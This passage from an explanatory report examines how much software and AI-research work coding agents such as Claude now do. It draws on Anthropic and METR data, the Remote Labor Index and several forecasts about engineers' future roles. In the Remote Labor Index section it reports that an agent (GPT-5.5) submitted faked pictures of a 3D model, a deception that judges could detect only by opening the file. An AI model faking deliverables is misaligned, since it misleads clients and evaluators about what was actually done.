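The model also rated how well each user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with five per prompt from a novice. Experts also succeeded more often. "Verified success" in the table means the model rated the session a success and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the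 work.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Gave up without any code, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted.

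A model rated the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, which could exaggerate the link between them. One sign of a novice was that Claude corrected the user more than the user corrected Claude, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look less expert. The study also excludes unattended runs, in which Claude probably makes more of the decisions. Anthropic couldn't see whether anybody used the code afterwards. The 70% figure is an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether people's share of the planning is falling.

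### What agents have taken on since

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At the level below full autonomy, Claude "leads" a task, which means it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At a lower level, it "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026).

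Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

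"Leading" in this sense includes a lot of planning, but a person still writes the prompt. An employee who asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing has already decided that the crash is worth investigating.

METR researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess, according to a summary on the website Globaia, is that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. According to the same summary, the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI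 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Newer models also reduce the time people need to reach a fixed goal. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a training program run faster using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

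The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including animation, architecture, data analysis and web applications. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the scores up to July, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives the latest score.

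| Date | Best agent | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the increase. By July, the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Still, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is very fast.

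The index measures work done after a client has decided what to ask for, and people still judge the results. In July, agents had much the same trouble checking the work as doing it. When the testers tried replacing the human judges with AI, it scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

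### The argument that the human role is temporary

Agents may also learn to specify work, check it and allocate compute, as they learned to write code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this argument about AI research. It describes how employees progress from following instructions ("the export button isn't working, please fix it") to designing their own approach to a goal, and then to deciding what the team should build next quarter. Claude can already do much of the first two. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. Anthropic thinks the judgment needed for deciding what to build might be "just another AI capability", one that models lack for a while and then acquire.

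Anthropic tested this judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's proposals better 51% of the time. Five months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%.

These moments favored the models because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher chose badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose all of a researcher's choices were like those in one group or the other. A model that made better suggestions for 64% of the bad choices and 20% of the good ones would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's choices were bad. The improvement over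 five months is evidence that models' judgment is getting better, but not that it is better than researchers' judgment.

Anthropic also offers a weaker version of the argument that doesn't depend on models acquiring good judgment. Most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do all of that, each person can direct far more work than before. In one experiment, agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

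Chris Paxton, who writes about robotics, is less sure that agents will take over judgment. *What Remains of Software Engineering* (Paxton, 2026) separates execution from judgment (choosing and formulating problems) and from taste (recognizing what is good). Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a clear objective, but most real problems don't have one.

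Feedback on product decisions is also slow. An agent learning to fix bugs can find out within seconds whether the tests pass. If the accounting company tries ten new products a year, it will need ten years to collect 100 results, and each result depends on that year's customers and competitors. A model developer could learn faster by combining results from thousands of companies, if those companies agreed to share them.

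### What may have to stay with people

**What people want has to come from people.** An agent can't decide for customers that they need refunds in their invoice export, but it could read their complaints, interview them and write the specification without an engineer. The case for human judgment is stronger when people disagree. Accountants may want to lock every invoice once it is sent, while salespeople may want to correct mistakes. Knowing what each group wants doesn't determine which one should get its way. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) notes that the planning theorists Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked" because they are ill-defined and involve competing objectives. A company may need a person to make these choices, though not necessarily an engineer.

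*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) predicts that people's value will shift toward specification, evaluation and "ownership of outcomes". Customers can't hold an agent responsible, so they will probably still demand that a person answer for the result. This doesn't protect many jobs, because one person can be responsible for the work of hundreds of agents. That person may also just approve the agents' decisions instead of making them.

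**Knowledge of users is local.** *Correctness, confidence, and context* compares code to the visible part of an iceberg because most of the knowledge people need to maintain a system is not in the code. For example, the support staff at the accounting company may know that its largest customer exports every invoice on the last day of the month, so an update that evening would be a disaster. An agent can take this into account once somebody writes it down, and companies that use agents heavily now write down much more. The advantage people get from local knowledge therefore shrinks over time, except for things nobody thought to record.

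Epoch AI has tested models on work that requires such context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the group's own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. The best two models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two most capable, met the standard for employees. Work that scores 65% is already good enough to be useful as a first draft. But a report can satisfy most of the criteria and still contain an error that makes it unusable, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks were done well enough to use.

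### Voss's ten-year forecast and the demand for software

Even if agents take over most of the work, engineers might keep their jobs because people want so much more software. Laurie Voss, who works on evaluating AI, bases a ten-year forecast on this idea in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026). The forecast assumes that agents will take over the whole process of developing software, and Voss tells readers who reject this assumption to stop reading. It also assumes that there is no upper limit to how much software people need.

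In support of the first assumption, Voss points out that models went from fixing about 50% of the bugs in standard tests to about 95% in two years. The best models score around 59% on newer, harder tests, and Voss expects those scores to rise in the same way. Voss predicts that agents will soon take over reviewing and maintaining code, followed by releasing software and keeping it running as it gains users. People may still decide what to build, define what "good" means, and make software a pleasure to use, though Voss is least sure about the last of these.

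Voss's reasoning is partly inconsistent. Voss thinks deciding what to build is the most durable part of the job because nobody Voss has seen gives it to an agent. But Voss hasn't seen anyone use agents to scale software to more users either, and still expects agents to take over that work. The better argument for the first two jobs on the list is that only a person can say what people want. Voss also earns a living from another job on the list, defining what "good" means.

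Voss illustrates the second assumption with a dentist's website that is bad because the dentist can't afford a better one. Many small businesses still run on a spreadsheet, a group chat and one person's memory, and they could plausibly buy software if it were cheaper. However, new apps in the main online stores have multiplied without increasing total use, so demand for some kinds of software has limits. A dentist's booking system is different because it doesn't have to compete for the public's attention.

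More demand helps engineers only if each product still needs some of their time. If a product takes 1,000 hours of people's work today and agents reduce this to 100, customers would have to buy ten times as many products for engineers to have as much work as before. At 10 hours, they would have to buy a hundred times as many. If agents need no help, no amount of demand creates work for engineers. Voss's forecast therefore depends on a third assumption, that agents will not learn to decide what to build.

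### "The End of Software Engineering"

*The End of Software Engineering*, by Cao, who works for an investment company in Shenzhen, sounds more extreme than Voss's forecast, but Cao has since softened it. A version dated June 11, 2026, retitled *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026), argues that software engineering "is not ending" and is growing into something larger.

Cao's main claim is that agents will replace many programs instead of writing them. Today, a customer exports invoices by clicking a button that runs code an engineer or agent wrote earlier. In Cao's version, the customer would ask an agent, which would write whatever code it needed, run it and discard it. Nobody would have to maintain that code, but the company would pay for tokens on every export. An accountant also needs the same invoices to produce the same total every time, which is easier to ensure with permanent code.

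Cao considers this shift inevitable because software gets too complex for people. If any two of a program's *n* components may or may not affect each other, the number of possible patterns is:

*2^(n(n − 1) ÷ 2)*

Ten components allow about 35 trillion patterns, and twelve allow about two million times as many. Cao argues that human capacity is fixed while a model's capacity grows with computing power, but the number of patterns grows too fast for models as well. A model that had to consider them all would need two million times the capacity to handle the two extra components. Engineers manage by dividing programs into parts that rarely affect each other, and Lopopolo's 500 packages suggest that agents need the same help.

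Cao also reports the strongest evidence against rapid full autonomy. In EvoClaw, a benchmark from early 2026, agents make a long series of changes to the same program, so early mistakes affect later work. Models that scored above 80% on separate tasks scored at most 38% on these series. Even a small error rate can cause a drop like this. If each change works 95% of the time and depends on all the earlier ones, the chance that 20 in a row work is only 36%. Newer models probably do better, but their errors still add up in long projects.

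Cao expects full autonomy to need several more years of research, and divides the future into four stages.

| Stage | Years | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents assist | 2023–2025 | Write and review |
| Agents complete whole tasks | 2025–2027 | State what they want and check the result |
| Agents work in teams | 2026–2029 | Manage products, design the overall system and check |
| Agents improve themselves | From 2028 | Set goals and ethical limits |

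The first three stages have arrived on time at some companies, but their predicted dates overlap so much that the forecast would have been hard to get wrong, so the last stage is the real test of it. Even in that stage, Cao leaves the goals to people, but gives no reason why agents that can redesign themselves couldn't also propose better goals.

### Forecasts that are already due

Some shorter forecasts are now due or nearly due. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The same month, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, expected most of the industry to have AI write nearly all of its code in the coming months (Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). In February, Becker, a METR researcher, expected people inside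 AI laboratories to go on working, in changed jobs, for between one year and many more, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. The other two forecasts in the table come from Anthropic.

| Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI does most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Missed at six months, and very likely to miss at twelve |
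| Cherny: AI writes nearly all code at most companies | "Coming months" | Close at some AI companies; no sign of it across the industry |
| Becker: people at AI laboratories keep working, in changed jobs | At least until early 2027 | Right so far |
| Anthropic: AI could complete tasks that take a person days | End of 2026 | Probably right, but hard to measure |
| Anthropic: Claude's code becomes better than its engineers' | Within the year | Undecided; a study in October found them about equal |

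Amodei's forecast is the boldest, and Anthropic's own figures are the best evidence against it. In August, seven months after he made it, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. If that share kept rising by about 4 percentage points a month, it would reach roughly 48% in January 2027, just under half. AI research differs from software engineering, and progress could speed up. But Anthropic uses agents more heavily than almost any other company, so the rest of the industry is very unlikely to reach that point before Anthropic does.

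Amodei was more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing, since Claude led almost none of this work when he spoke. He would also have been nearly right about Anthropic if he had predicted only that AI would write most of the code. Cherny predicted this for the whole industry. Even at Anthropic, his "pretty much 100%" was higher than the 70% to 90% a company spokesperson gave at the time. Both men work for Anthropic, which sells coding agents.

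Anthropic's forecast about longer tasks extrapolates a trend. The length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, has recently doubled about every four months. It was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, so at that rate it should have reached about 48 hours, or six working days, by late 2026. METR found that the later Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but this was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR needs longer tasks to find out whether the trend continued, and people have to spend days on each one to time it.
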